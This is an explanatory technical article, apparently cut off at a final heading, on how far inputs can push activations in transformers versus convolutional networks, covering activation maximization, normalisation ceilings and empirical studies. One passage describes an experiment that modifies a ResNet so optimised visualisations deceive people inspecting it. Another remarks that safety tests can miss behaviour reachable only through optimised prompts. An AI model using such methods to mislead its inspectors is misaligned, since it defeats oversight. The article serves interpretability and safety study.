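# How far inputs can push the internal states of transformers, compared with convolutional networks

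## Internal states, reachable ranges and the argument from vision

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word, through a long calculation that produces many intermediate numbers. Convolutional networks, the classic design for image recognition, and transformers, the design behind today's large language models, compute these numbers in different ways. The inputs and the arithmetic applied to them determine how large each number can become and which combinations can occur together. Researchers have long experimented with convolutional networks by synthesising images that make chosen parts of a network respond as strongly as possible. People sometimes extend the conclusions from these experiments to transformers. Judging whether those conclusions hold requires examining both designs,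 starting with a few definitions.

### Activations, layers and convolutional networks

A network is a chain of layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the simplest kind of layer as $z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$. Layer $i$ multiplies the previous layer's vector by a matrix of learned weights $W_i$, adds a learned offset $b_i$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each number computed this way for a given input is an *activation*, and the vector of activations at one layer is an *internal state*.

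An internal state $z$ is a point in a space with one axis per activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) treat both single units and combinations of units as directions in this space. The activation along a direction $w$ is the weighted sum $w \cdot z$. In their experience, random directions often seem interpretable too, though less often than the axes, so studying only single units would miss some directions that seem interpretable.

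In a convolutional network the matrix $W$ has a special form. A small filter slides across the image and applies the same few weights at every position, which produces a map of responses (a channel) for each filter. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give the standard block of such a network as

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BatchNorm}(\mathrm{Conv}(x))).$$

Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) shifts and rescales each channel. In a trained network it uses stored averages, so it is a fixed linear step like the convolution before it, and the ReLU is the only nonlinear step.

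### How a transformer computes its states

A transformer for text starts from tokens, the words and word fragments into which a program called a tokenizer splits a passage. The vocabulary of possible tokens is finite, and an embedding table holds one vector of $d$ numbers for each. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the computation for Llama, a family of open-weight language models whose design strongly influenced later ones. For a passage of $T$ tokens, the model stacks their vectors into a table $H_1$ with $T$ rows and $d$ columns. A sequence of blocks then updates the table, always by addition:

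$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)).$$

The running vector in each row is the *residual stream* at that token. RMSNorm rescales every row to a fixed length. LayerNorm, an older method, subtracts the row's mean first. Both usually include a *gain*, a learned multiplier for each coordinate. The formula describes the *pre-norm* design, in which the block $F_i$ receives a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalised original. Early transformers normalised at the output of each block, but modern ones consistently normalise before the block, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

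The blocks $F_i$ alternate between attention blocks, which move information between positions, and feed-forward blocks, which work on each position alone. An attention block consists of several heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update a token, a head takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. Softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the head outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers. The block then joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by a matrix. A feed-forward block multiplies the normalised vector up to a wider layer, typically three or four times $d$, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies the result back down to $d$ numbers. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. After the last block, a normalisation and a matrix produce a score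 for every token in the vocabulary.

An internal state in a transformer belongs to one layer and one token position, so a 50-token prompt produces 50 internal states at each layer. Each state depends on its own token and all the tokens before it. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for an activation just after the nonlinearity in a feed-forward block, and use "unit" or "dimension" for other individual activations, such as a coordinate of the residual stream. A neuron's input has just passed through a normalisation, whereas a residual coordinate is a running total that nothing rescales.

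### Reachable sets and reachable ranges

Fix a set of permitted inputs $X$ and a layer $\ell$, and write $z_\ell(x)$ for the internal state at that layer on input $x$. The *reachable set* is the image of the permitted inputs:

$$R_\ell(X) = \{\, z_\ell(x) : x \in X \,\}.$$

The idea of a reachable set comes from formal verification, which tries to prove properties of programs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) defines the set for a convolutional network layer by layer, with each layer's reachable set serving as the next layer's input set. The set includes only states that arise when the network runs unmodified from an input, not states written into memory partway through.

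The choice of $X$ matters. Verification researchers often use all images within a small distance of one photograph, because they usually want to know whether tiny changes can flip its label. Finding the extremes of the internal states requires a much larger set. For an image model, this is every array of pixels between 0 and 1, including static that no camera would record. For a language model, it is every token sequence that fits into the context window.

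The *reachable range* is a humbler object, the interval between the lowest and highest value that permitted inputs give to one activation or one direction. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats the search for these end points as a simpler problem than finding the whole set. Simpler, and also much less informative, as a toy network from the same survey makes plain. It has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and its first hidden layer computes

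$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The value of $h_1$ ranges from 0 to 5, $h_2$ is always 0, and $h_3$ ranges from 0 to 1. The state $(0, 0, 1)$ is within all three ranges, but no image produces it, because $h_3 = 1$ requires the first pixel to be black and the second white, and that image gives $h_1 = 1$. Even a complete list of ranges therefore describes only a box around the reachable set, and the set may fill little of that box.

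### Three numbers that pass for "the maximum"

Nobody can compute these sets exactly for a network of realistic size. A ReLU treats negative and positive inputs differently, so an exact method has to split the set into cases. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the number of pieces then grows exponentially and that such methods scale poorly to deep networks. People instead quote one of three substitutes, and much confusion comes from swapping one for another.

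One is a provable bound. The method that needs the least compute carries an interval for each activation forward through the network and always assumes the worst combination. In the toy network, one unit of the second hidden layer computes $v = -h_1 + 4h_2 + 9h_3$ before its ReLU. Given the ranges above, $v$ cannot exceed $-0 + 0 + 9 = 9$. This bound is valid but slightly loose, because it assumes the unreachable state $(0,0,1)$. The true maximum is 8, at the image with a black first pixel and a white second one. Such slack can accumulate over many layers, and a loose bound is little help in determining which values inputs can actually produce.

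The highest value that an optimiser finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, because an actual input produces it but a better input may exist. Suppose a search on the toy network starts at $x = (0.8, 0.1)$ and follows the slope of $v$ uphill. Throughout the search, $x_2$ stays below $x_1$ and the ReLU in $h_3$ outputs zero, so the slope does not show that a brighter second pixel would help. The search stalls at the all-black image with $v = 0$. The same procedure reaches $v = 8$ when it starts with $x_2$ above $x_1$. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the same pair of estimates for a network's worst-case error, with attacks giving a lower bound and certificates an upper bound on an exact value that is intractable to compute.

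The *natural maximum* is the highest value in a large sample of ordinary data. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) selects strongly activating photographs this way from the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) uses the top examples from 500 million tokens of text for comparison. The natural maximum depends on the sample, and adding data can raise it but never lower it. If neighbouring pixels in ordinary two-pixel images never differ by more than 0.2, the toy unit's natural maximum is at most 1.6, far below the 8 that a permitted image can reach.

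When the sample consists of permitted inputs, the numbers stand in this order:

$$\text{natural maximum} \;\le\; \text{true maximum} \;\le\; \text{proved bound}.$$

The optimiser's best value also lies at or below the true maximum, but it can be above or below the natural maximum; the stalled search above ended below it. A search that finds a value above the natural maximum shows that inputs can push an activation past the largest value in the sample, but failure to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

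### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the standard search of this kind, *activation maximization*. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) states it as finding $x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the chosen activation and the network's weights stay frozen. One starts from an image of random noise, computes how $a$ would respond to a slight change in each pixel, moves all pixels a small step in the direction that increases $a$, and repeats. The problem is non-convex, meaning $a$ can have many separate peaks, so the procedure can be expected to find only a local one. Different random starts often lead to similar images, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out higher peaks elsewhere. Without further constraints, the search tends to produce unrecognisable high-frequency static. One such image strongly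 activated the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier but looked nothing like a pepper. Researchers who want readable pictures therefore subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for unnatural images and maximise $a(x) - R(x)$. This helps interpretation, but the search now trades activation for realism, so the readable pictures in the literature are a poor guide to a unit's maximum activation.

### The argument from vision

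The argument from vision starts with convolutional networks, where optimised images drive units harder than natural images do. Geirhos and colleagues report that the resulting activations are usually substantially larger. Since a transformer is also a stack of learned matrices and nonlinear functions, the conclusion is that inputs should be able to push its internal states far outside their usual range too.

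"Push internal states far outside their usual range" can mean at least three things, however, and the vision results support them very unequally.

- The *range claim*: inputs can drive single activations well beyond their natural maximum.
- The *growth claim*: an activation keeps growing as the input moves further in one direction.
- The *whole-state claim*: inputs can produce nearly any complete internal state.

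In the toy network, the range claim holds for the unit $v$, whose true maximum is five times its natural maximum. The growth claim holds for the formula, because doubling both pixels doubles $v$, although pixel brightness in a real image can't exceed 1. The whole-state claim fails because $h_2$ is always zero, and the state $(0,0,1)$ is unreachable even though it has $h_2 = 0$.

Activation maximization bears directly on the range claim but hardly at all on the whole-state claim, because the optimiser controls only one number and the resulting image determines the rest of the state. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image optimised for the class "hartebeest", an African antelope, which is likely to excite the unit for "impala" as well, sometimes more strongly than the target. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images pass through a network largely along different paths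 from natural ones. Both observations concern the other activations that accompany an extreme one, and neither suggests that an experimenter could choose them at will.

Normalisation to a fixed length could undermine the growth claim, because the block's input stays the same length even when the residual stream grows. It doesn't necessarily affect the range claim, because an unusual input could still align the normalised vector more closely with a neuron's preferred direction than ordinary text ever does.

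### Why reachability matters, and two differences to keep apart

Anyone who holds a model's weights can overwrite its internal states. In activation steering, for instance, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the residual stream during computation and observes how the model's behaviour changes. A user of a chat service can only type prompts. If a steered state lies in the reachable set, some prompt could in principle produce it and the behaviour that follows. If it does not, the experiment shows what a person with the weights can do, which Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) insist is a different security problem in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. The range claim also matters in practice, because a safety test that samples ordinary prompts will miss whatever a model does at activations that only an optimised prompt can reach.

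The comparison with vision changes both the architecture, with its normalisation, softmax averages and additive stream, and the type of input. Pixels vary continuously, so a search can follow the gradient in small steps, but tokens are discrete. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", and a user cannot enter "cat" at double strength. The number of prompts that fit into a context window is enormous but finite, so the reachable set of a text model consists of separate points, which are hard to search. Thompson and colleagues point out that earlier attempts optimised the continuous embedding vectors and then replaced each with the nearest real token, which can lose much of the activation.

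If a prompt search raises an activation only modestly, the cause is therefore unclear. Normalisation may have capped the activation, the vocabulary may contain no tokens that would push it higher, or the optimiser may have missed a prompt that would. Attributing the limit to the architecture requires comparing transformers and convolutional networks on the same type of input. Vision transformers make this possible because they feed pixels into transformer blocks.

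## ReLU convolutional networks: unbounded functions on bounded images

The growth claim is strongest for networks built from ReLUs. Simple algebra shows that nothing inside such a network limits its activations, but image inputs do, because pixels have a maximum brightness.

### Scaling an input

Multiplying a number by a positive factor $a$ never changes its sign, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Matrix multiplication behaves the same way, since $W(ax) = a\,Wx$. A layer without offsets therefore turns an input $a$ times as large into an output $a$ times as large. The next layer does the same with what it receives, and so the whole network $f$ satisfies

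$$f(ax) = a f(x) \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

ReLU is positively homogeneous, which means that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Convolution is a kind of matrix multiplication, so it has this property too. So do max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a channel, and the shortcuts of a residual network (ResNet), which add a layer's input to its output. In a network built from these operations, if an image gives a unit a positive value, doubling every pixel value doubles the unit's value. The doubling can be repeated without limit, so the unit has no maximum.

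Trained networks have constant offsets, called biases, which break the exact relation but don't stop the growth. When an image $u$ is scaled by a factor $t$, a first-layer unit receives $t(w \cdot u) + b$. Once $t$ is large enough, the sign of this sum stops changing, so the unit's output is either zero or a straight-line function of $t$. Second-layer units receive weighted sums of these outputs, which are also straight-line functions of $t$, so the same argument applies to them and to each later layer. Since a network has finitely many layers, every activation follows a formula $pt + q$ beyond some value of $t$.

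The slope $p$ has a simple meaning. Taking the factor $t$ out of a layer gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W(tu) + b) = t\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wu + b/t),$$

and repeating the step through the network shows that enlarging the input $t$ times has the same effect as dividing every bias by $t$ and multiplying the result by $t$. As $t$ grows, the biases fade out, so $p$ is the value that the same network without biases would give for $u$. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2t - 2)$, for example, starts at 3, falls to 2 at $t = 1$ and rises to 4 at $t = 3$. After that it equals $2t - 2$ forever, and without its biases it would be $2t$.

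$p$ need not be positive. Along many rays, a unit's input slopes downwards and the ReLU keeps the output at zero. The growth claim therefore holds only in some directions, even in these networks, but growth in one direction is enough to make the function unbounded.

Searching for the input that maximizes a function has no solution if the function has no maximum. *Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which is about detecting Alzheimer's disease, avoids this problem by defining activation maximization over inputs of a fixed length, $\|x\| = \rho$. In a network without biases, the choice of $\rho$ hardly matters, because $f(\rho u) = \rho f(u)$ and so the same direction $u$ maximizes $f$ at every length. With biases, the maximizing direction can change with $\rho$.

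### Batch normalisation after training

Batch normalisation sounds like something that ought to keep activations in check. For one channel it computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch of images. If somebody multiplied all the values entering this step by ten, the mean and standard deviation would grow tenfold as well, and $y$ would barely change.

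In a trained network, stored averages replace these statistics, so every symbol on the right except $z$ is a constant. The formula reduces to $y = sz + c$, with $s = \gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$ and $c = \beta - s\mu$. Engineers often fold $s$ and $c$ into the weights and bias of the preceding convolution and delete the normalisation step.

Suppose the stored mean is 2, the stored standard deviation is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. An incoming value of 3 becomes 2 and an incoming value of 30 becomes 56, so a tenfold increase in the input produces a 28-fold increase in the output. Layer normalisation in transformers, by contrast, recomputes its statistics for every input, even after training.

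### The pixel box

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255. The permitted images then form a box with every coordinate between 0 and 1. A ReLU network is a continuous function, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded box always has a largest value. Every activation therefore has a finite range, although ReLU itself has no upper limit.

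For example, a filter that covers three by three pixels in three colours has 27 weights. Let 14 of them be $+0.1$ and 13 be $-0.1$, with no bias. The response is largest when every input under a positive weight is 1 and every input under a negative weight is 0, which gives $14 \times 0.1 = 1.4$. The reverse patch gives the smallest response, $-1.3$. After the ReLU, the output for any patch lies between 0 and 1.4.

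The best patch can't be scaled up within the box because its brightest inputs are already at 1. Only a dimmer image can be, and one whose brightest value is 0.1 can be multiplied by at most ten. If the best patch could be multiplied by ten, the response without a bias would be 14. With a bias of $-0.5$, the response would rise from 0.9 to 13.5, a factor of 15.

Patches within the box can still produce much larger responses than ordinary photographs do. An all-white patch gives this filter a response of only 0.1, because the positive and negative weights almost cancel. If the 27 values in a natural patch all stay within 0.1 of some common brightness, the response can't exceed 0.36, which it reaches when the common brightness is 0.9. The best permitted patch gives nearly four times as much, purely because its values switch between the two extremes wherever the weights change sign. The range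 claim can therefore hold even for a network whose inputs are bounded.

Many networks subtract an average colour from the image and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. With the common mean of 0.485 and standard deviation of 0.229 for red, red values range from about $-2.12$ to $2.25$. An input of zero then corresponds to the average colour instead of black, so scaling up the input raises the picture's contrast, but only until a value reaches the limit of its range.

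A finite range can still be large. Suppose each unit in the second layer reads 100 first-layer units like the one above, half through weights of $+0.1$ and half through $-0.1$. Carrying intervals forward, as in the toy network, bounds its output by $50 \times 0.1 \times 1.4 = 7$. Each further layer of this kind multiplies the bound by five, so by the tenth layer it is about 2.7 million. The true maximum is probably far lower, since reaching the bound would require the same 27 inputs to take incompatible values. This calculation doesn't show how much lower, so experiments are needed to estimate the values that images actually produce.

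### Convolutional networks that do limit their activations

Some well-known vision networks contain steps that the algebra above leaves out. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, applies local response normalisation after its first two convolutional layers. This step divides the response $a_i$ of channel $i$ by a quantity that depends on the responses of neighbouring channels at the same position:

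$$\frac{a_i}{\left(2 + 10^{-4} \sum_j a_j^2\right)^{3/4}},$$

where the sum covers five channels, including $i$ itself. If only one of the five is active, a response of 20 becomes 11.7, a response of 200 becomes 52, and a response of 2,000 becomes 22. The output rises, peaks and then falls. An AlexNet input scaled far beyond the pixel box would therefore send a weaker and weaker signal to the deeper layers, until they computed much the same thing as for a blank image. GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1, has the same kind of step in its early layers. Results from these two networks can support the range claim, but they say nothing in favour of unlimited growth.

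Other convolutional networks, including many in the MobileNet family, cap their activations with ReLU6, which computes $\min(6, \max(0, z))$. No input can push a ReLU6 unit's output above 6, so an optimised image can exceed the natural maximum only if no photograph already drives the unit to 6.

The softmax at the end of a classifier also caps the output, since a class probability can't exceed 1. Researchers usually avoid this cap by maximising the score that enters the softmax. Another reason to do so, given in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), is that a class's probability can rise without any increase in its own score if the scores of the other classes fall.

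### How far optimised images exceed photographs

*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) treats the search through photographs and the search through all images as one problem, maximising the same activation over a set $\mathcal{X}$. For photographs, $\mathcal{X}$ is a finite dataset, and for all images it is a continuous space. The range claim is about the gap between the two maxima.

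Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, measured this gap for a unit whose values they report in full. They wanted to find images that excite neurons in living brains, where experimenters cannot compute a gradient, and used convolutional networks as a test bed. A generator network turns a vector of numbers, the code, into a picture. A genetic algorithm then recombines and mutates the codes whose pictures produced the highest activations. One run tries 10,000 pictures, in 500 generations of 20.

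The unit was the "goldfish" score, before the softmax, of CaffeNet, a slightly modified AlexNet. The highest activation from 10,000 random ImageNet photographs was 30.67. The highest from all 1,431,167 photographs was 40.55, from a picture of a goldfish. The optimised image gave 72.42, which is 1.79 times the highest activation from any of the photographs.

Adding more photographs would close that gap slowly, because Xiao and Kreiman found that the highest value in a random sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the sample's size. For the goldfish unit, it rose by about 10 while the sample grew 143-fold. At that pace, matching the optimised image would take something like ten trillion photographs. This is a crude extrapolation from two values of one unit, but it gives some idea of how far 72.42 lies outside the ordinary range.

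The result also holds for many units besides the goldfish one. The experiment covered seven networks, including versions of ResNet and Inception, with about 100 units in each of four layers. As a group, the optimised images produced significantly higher activations than the best ImageNet photographs in every layer tested except the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The study's preprint, *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019), reports that the ratios were higher in late layers than in early or output layers. The goldfish ratio of 1.8 comes from an output layer, so it may understate what is possible in late hidden layers. It also describes only one unit, so it can't be generalised to all convolutional networks.

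All these values are lower bounds on the true maxima, and there are signs that some are loose. When Xiao and Kreiman started the search from good photographs instead of poor ones, the second layer showed no measurable gain. In the output layer, each step from the worst to the middling to the best starting images raised the median ratio by up to 0.35. Two other search algorithms also beat the genetic algorithm in the later layers. However, different random starts changed the final activation by less than 10%, and Xiao and Kreiman report that in an artificial model with a known maximum, the method essentially found it in most cases.

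In the preprint, the genetic algorithm did poorly in most layers when it searched pixels directly, without the generator, although in the second layer it did as well as any other version. The networks and the allowed range of pixel values were the same throughout. Someone who had tried only raw pixels might have wrongly concluded that the deeper units could not be driven much higher.

Comparing such ratios between studies requires care because studies measure "the activation of a channel" differently. A channel is a map of responses. Xiao and Kreiman record only the response at its center, Borowski and colleagues average over the map, and Nanfack and colleagues sum the squared responses. If an image doubles every response in a map, the first two measures double and the third quadruples. The stopping rule also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues note that a search may stop after a set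 number of steps or once the activation reaches a chosen threshold. If a threshold is used, the final value partly reflects the experimenter's choice of threshold.

Geirhos and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an experiment meant to show that somebody with access to a network's weights could deceive people who inspect it with optimised images. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they gave each unit an extra term, computed by a new filter with a strongly negative bias. They set the bias from the highest activation that natural images produced in that filter. The term stays at zero on photographs, but an optimiser that drives the unit beyond its natural range switches the term on, and the term then determines what the optimised picture looks like. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change. The method depends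 on what they call a "large gap" between activations from optimised and natural images, and it could hardly have worked on a whole layer if such gaps were rare. They don't report the gap as a ratio.

They then repeated the attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with small worst-case changes, here up to 4/255 per colour value, so that it learns to ignore those changes. In this network, the range of activations from photographs was closer to the range from optimised images. For some units, a photograph gave a slightly higher value than the optimised image. Photographs are also permitted inputs, so in those cases the search had missed the true maximum. Both networks have the same convolutions, ReLUs and batch normalisation, so the gap between the two ranges depends on training as well as on the network's operations.

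### What happens to the rest of the internal state

A high value in one unit doesn't determine the values of the others. Geirhos and colleagues examined this in an unmodified Inception-V1. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten optimised images for each class's output unit, and recorded the activations in every layer. If the network processes the optimised image for an airplane as it processes a photograph of one, the two images should activate similar units in the layers before the output.

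They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the activations in two internal states rank from lowest to highest. They scaled the results so that the similarity between two photographs of the same class was 1 and between photographs of different classes was 0. Comparing every pair of images in every layer would have taken around 1,800 years, so they used a sample.

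Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0, meaning that the optimised airplane was about as similar to photographs of airplanes as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third, as expected, since the optimiser was targeting a unit at the very end. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

These scores show that the optimised images changed the pattern of activity as well as the height of one peak. Rank correlation ignores scale, so an internal state with every activation ten times as large would correlate perfectly with the original. If the optimised images had only scaled up ordinary states, as the formula $f(ax) = af(x)$ might suggest, the scores would have been near 1.

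Geirhos and colleagues used two further collections of photographs to test whether any unusual image would do the same. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, whose accuracy drops by 10 to 15%. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled one another far more than optimised images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers, so a modest change in the kind of photograph can't explain the finding. The researchers admit that the optimised images may be much further from ordinary images than NINCO's photographs are.

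Zhu and Cangelosi suggest why that distance could be so large. Natural images consist mostly of smooth, gradual changes, while the gradient of an activation often has large high-frequency components, in which brightness flips from one pixel to the next. An unconstrained search therefore produces an image that looks like static. They counteract this by optimising the image's frequency components, and they randomly shift, scale and rotate the image at each step.

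The range claim still holds, because the optimised image is a permitted input and the unit reaches the recorded value. The experiment also shows that inputs can push a convolutional network into internal states that differ from its usual ones in many activations at once. This is evidence against treating the optimised image's state as the state for an ordinary airplane with a single unit turned up. The evidence covers only output units in one network and one way of making optimised images, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might behave differently.

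They also prove that a unit's maximum reveals very little about its ordinary behaviour unless one already knows a good deal about the function. Suppose we know a unit's highest and lowest values and the images that produce them. Guessing the midpoint of those values for every other image is never wrong by more than half the range. No rule can guarantee a smaller error for general neural networks, or even for piecewise linear functions like those that ReLU networks compute, because two functions can agree at both extremes and differ almost everywhere else.

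That is a worst case, and the problem seems less severe in trained networks. Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a channel in Inception-V1 and asked them which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten participants with some knowledge of such networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images as a guide and 92% with strongly and weakly activating photographs, where guessing would give 50%. The extremes therefore do carry information about ordinary behaviour. In a second experiment, 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, were also more accurate with photographs (91%) than with optimised images (72%) in the condition closest to the first experiment.

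The test gave photographs some advantage, because the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this by arguing that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. The new photographs also came from the two ends of the activation range, which made the task about as easy as possible, so the scores are weak evidence of how well people could predict responses in the middle.

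## Layer normalization: a fixed-length input to every block

Unlike batch normalisation in a trained network, the normalisation in a transformer divides each state by its own size. Each block therefore receives a vector of nearly the same length whatever the prompt, which bounds everything the block computes from it. The bound is high, and a randomly oriented state produces values far below it.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

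Let $h$ be the residual stream at one token, with $d$ coordinates and length $\|h\| = \sqrt{h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$. LayerNorm starts from the mean and variance of the coordinates:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^2.$$

Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, writes the whole operation as

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu \mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b,$$

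where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gain $g$ starts at 1 everywhere and the bias $b$ at 0, and training adjusts both. The constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and usually the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d + \epsilon}}.$$

With a gain of 1, RMSNorm turns the state $(10, 0, 0, 0)$ into $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, and LayerNorm turns it into roughly $(1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58)$. The state $(1000, 0, 0, 0)$ gives the same two results.

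*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) explains the geometry in two steps. Subtracting the mean removes the part of $h$ that points along $\mathbf{1}$, so the remaining coordinates sum to zero. The remaining vector, $h_\perp$, has length $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, and dividing it by $\sigma$ leaves a length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) condenses this into one formula. If $n$ stands for the normalised state before the gain and bias, and $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore, then

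$$n = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_\perp}{\|h_\perp\|} \;\text{ (LayerNorm)}, \qquad n = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} \;\text{ (RMSNorm)}.$$

RMSNorm discards one number, the length of the state, and LayerNorm discards two, the length and the mean. Strictly speaking, this refutes the whole-state claim for a block's input, because almost no vectors have the length that normalization produces. The refutation is weak, though, because in a model with 4,096 coordinates, normalization still leaves at least 4,094 numbers free to vary. Any serious limit on their combinations must come from something other than normalization.

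### Ceilings for coordinates and neurons

Under RMSNorm the squares of the coordinates of $n$ add up to $d$, so no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$. A coordinate reaches $\sqrt{d}$ only when all the others are zero.

LayerNorm lowers this ceiling very slightly, because its coordinates must also sum to zero. If one coordinate equals $m$, the other $d-1$ must add up to $-m$. They use the least squared length when they share this total equally, at $-m/(d-1)$ each, which costs $m^2/(d-1)$ altogether. Therefore

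$$m^2 + \frac{m^2}{d-1} \le d, \quad\text{which gives}\quad m \le \sqrt{d-1}.$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, the two ceilings are 64 and 63.99.

The ceiling for a feed-forward neuron follows from the same fixed length. As Ferrando and colleagues describe it, the value entering a neuron's nonlinearity (its pre-activation) is the dot product of the block's input with a weight vector $w$. The gain can move from the input to the weights without changing the result, since $w \cdot (g \odot n) = (w \odot g) \cdot n$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

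$$w \cdot (g \odot n) \le \sqrt{d}\,\|w \odot g\|,$$

with equality when $n$ points in the same direction as $w \odot g$. Any biases add a constant. Under LayerNorm, the part of $w \odot g$ along $\mathbf{1}$ contributes nothing, so the exact maximum is a little lower.

The gain can make the ceiling differ greatly between coordinates. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that the few fixed coordinates that are unusually large at most tokens often have a tiny gain. In one example the gain was 0.006, compared with an average of 1. With $d = 4{,}096$, a coordinate with that gain can't exceed about 0.4 in the block's input, while one with a gain of 1 can reach 64.

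Many current models, including Llama, use gated feed-forward blocks, in which each neuron's value is the product of two projections. One projection first passes through SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. If both weight vectors have length 1 after the gain is applied, and $d = 4{,}096$, the product can reach $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ when the two vectors point the same way. When they are perpendicular, the input that maximizes the product lies halfway between them and gives about $45 \times 45$, or 2,048. Gating therefore raises the maximum from $\sqrt{d}$ to a value proportional to $d$.

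A transformer's next-token scores also have upper limits, because the last normalisation comes just before the output matrix. Each token's score is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the length of its weight vector, measured after the vector is multiplied elementwise by the gain.

### Scaling a state and turning it

When $\epsilon$ is negligible, multiplying $h$ by a positive number leaves $n$ unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator grow equally. Riechers also works out the exact effect of $\epsilon$ under LayerNorm. The normalised state has length

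$$\|n\| = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1 + d\epsilon/\|h_\perp\|^2}},$$

which is always slightly below $\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and the default $\epsilon$, a centered state of length 1 comes out at 98% of the full length, and one of length 10 at 99.98%. Lengthening the state from 10 to 1,000 therefore changes the block's input by only 0.02%. The input grows roughly in proportion to the state only when the state is much shorter than 0.2.

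The growth claim, which holds for ReLU networks in some directions, therefore fails for the input to a transformer block. Doubling the residual stream at every token leaves the activations of the block's neurons almost unchanged.

Pushing a state along one direction differs from scaling it, because the push also turns the state. Suppose that $h$ is perpendicular to a unit-length direction $u$, and that something upstream adds $t$ times $u$ to it. Under RMSNorm, the normalised state's projection on $u$ is

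$$n \cdot u = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + t^2}}.$$

If $d$ is 4,096 and $h$ has length 64, a push of 10 gives a projection of 9.9, a push of 64 gives 45, and a push of 640 gives 63.7. A push of 6,400 adds only another 0.3. The projection grows almost linearly at first, as it would in a ReLU network, then flattens once the push is longer than the original state. Someone who tried only small pushes could easily mistake the early growth for unlimited growth.

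### How much room the ceiling leaves

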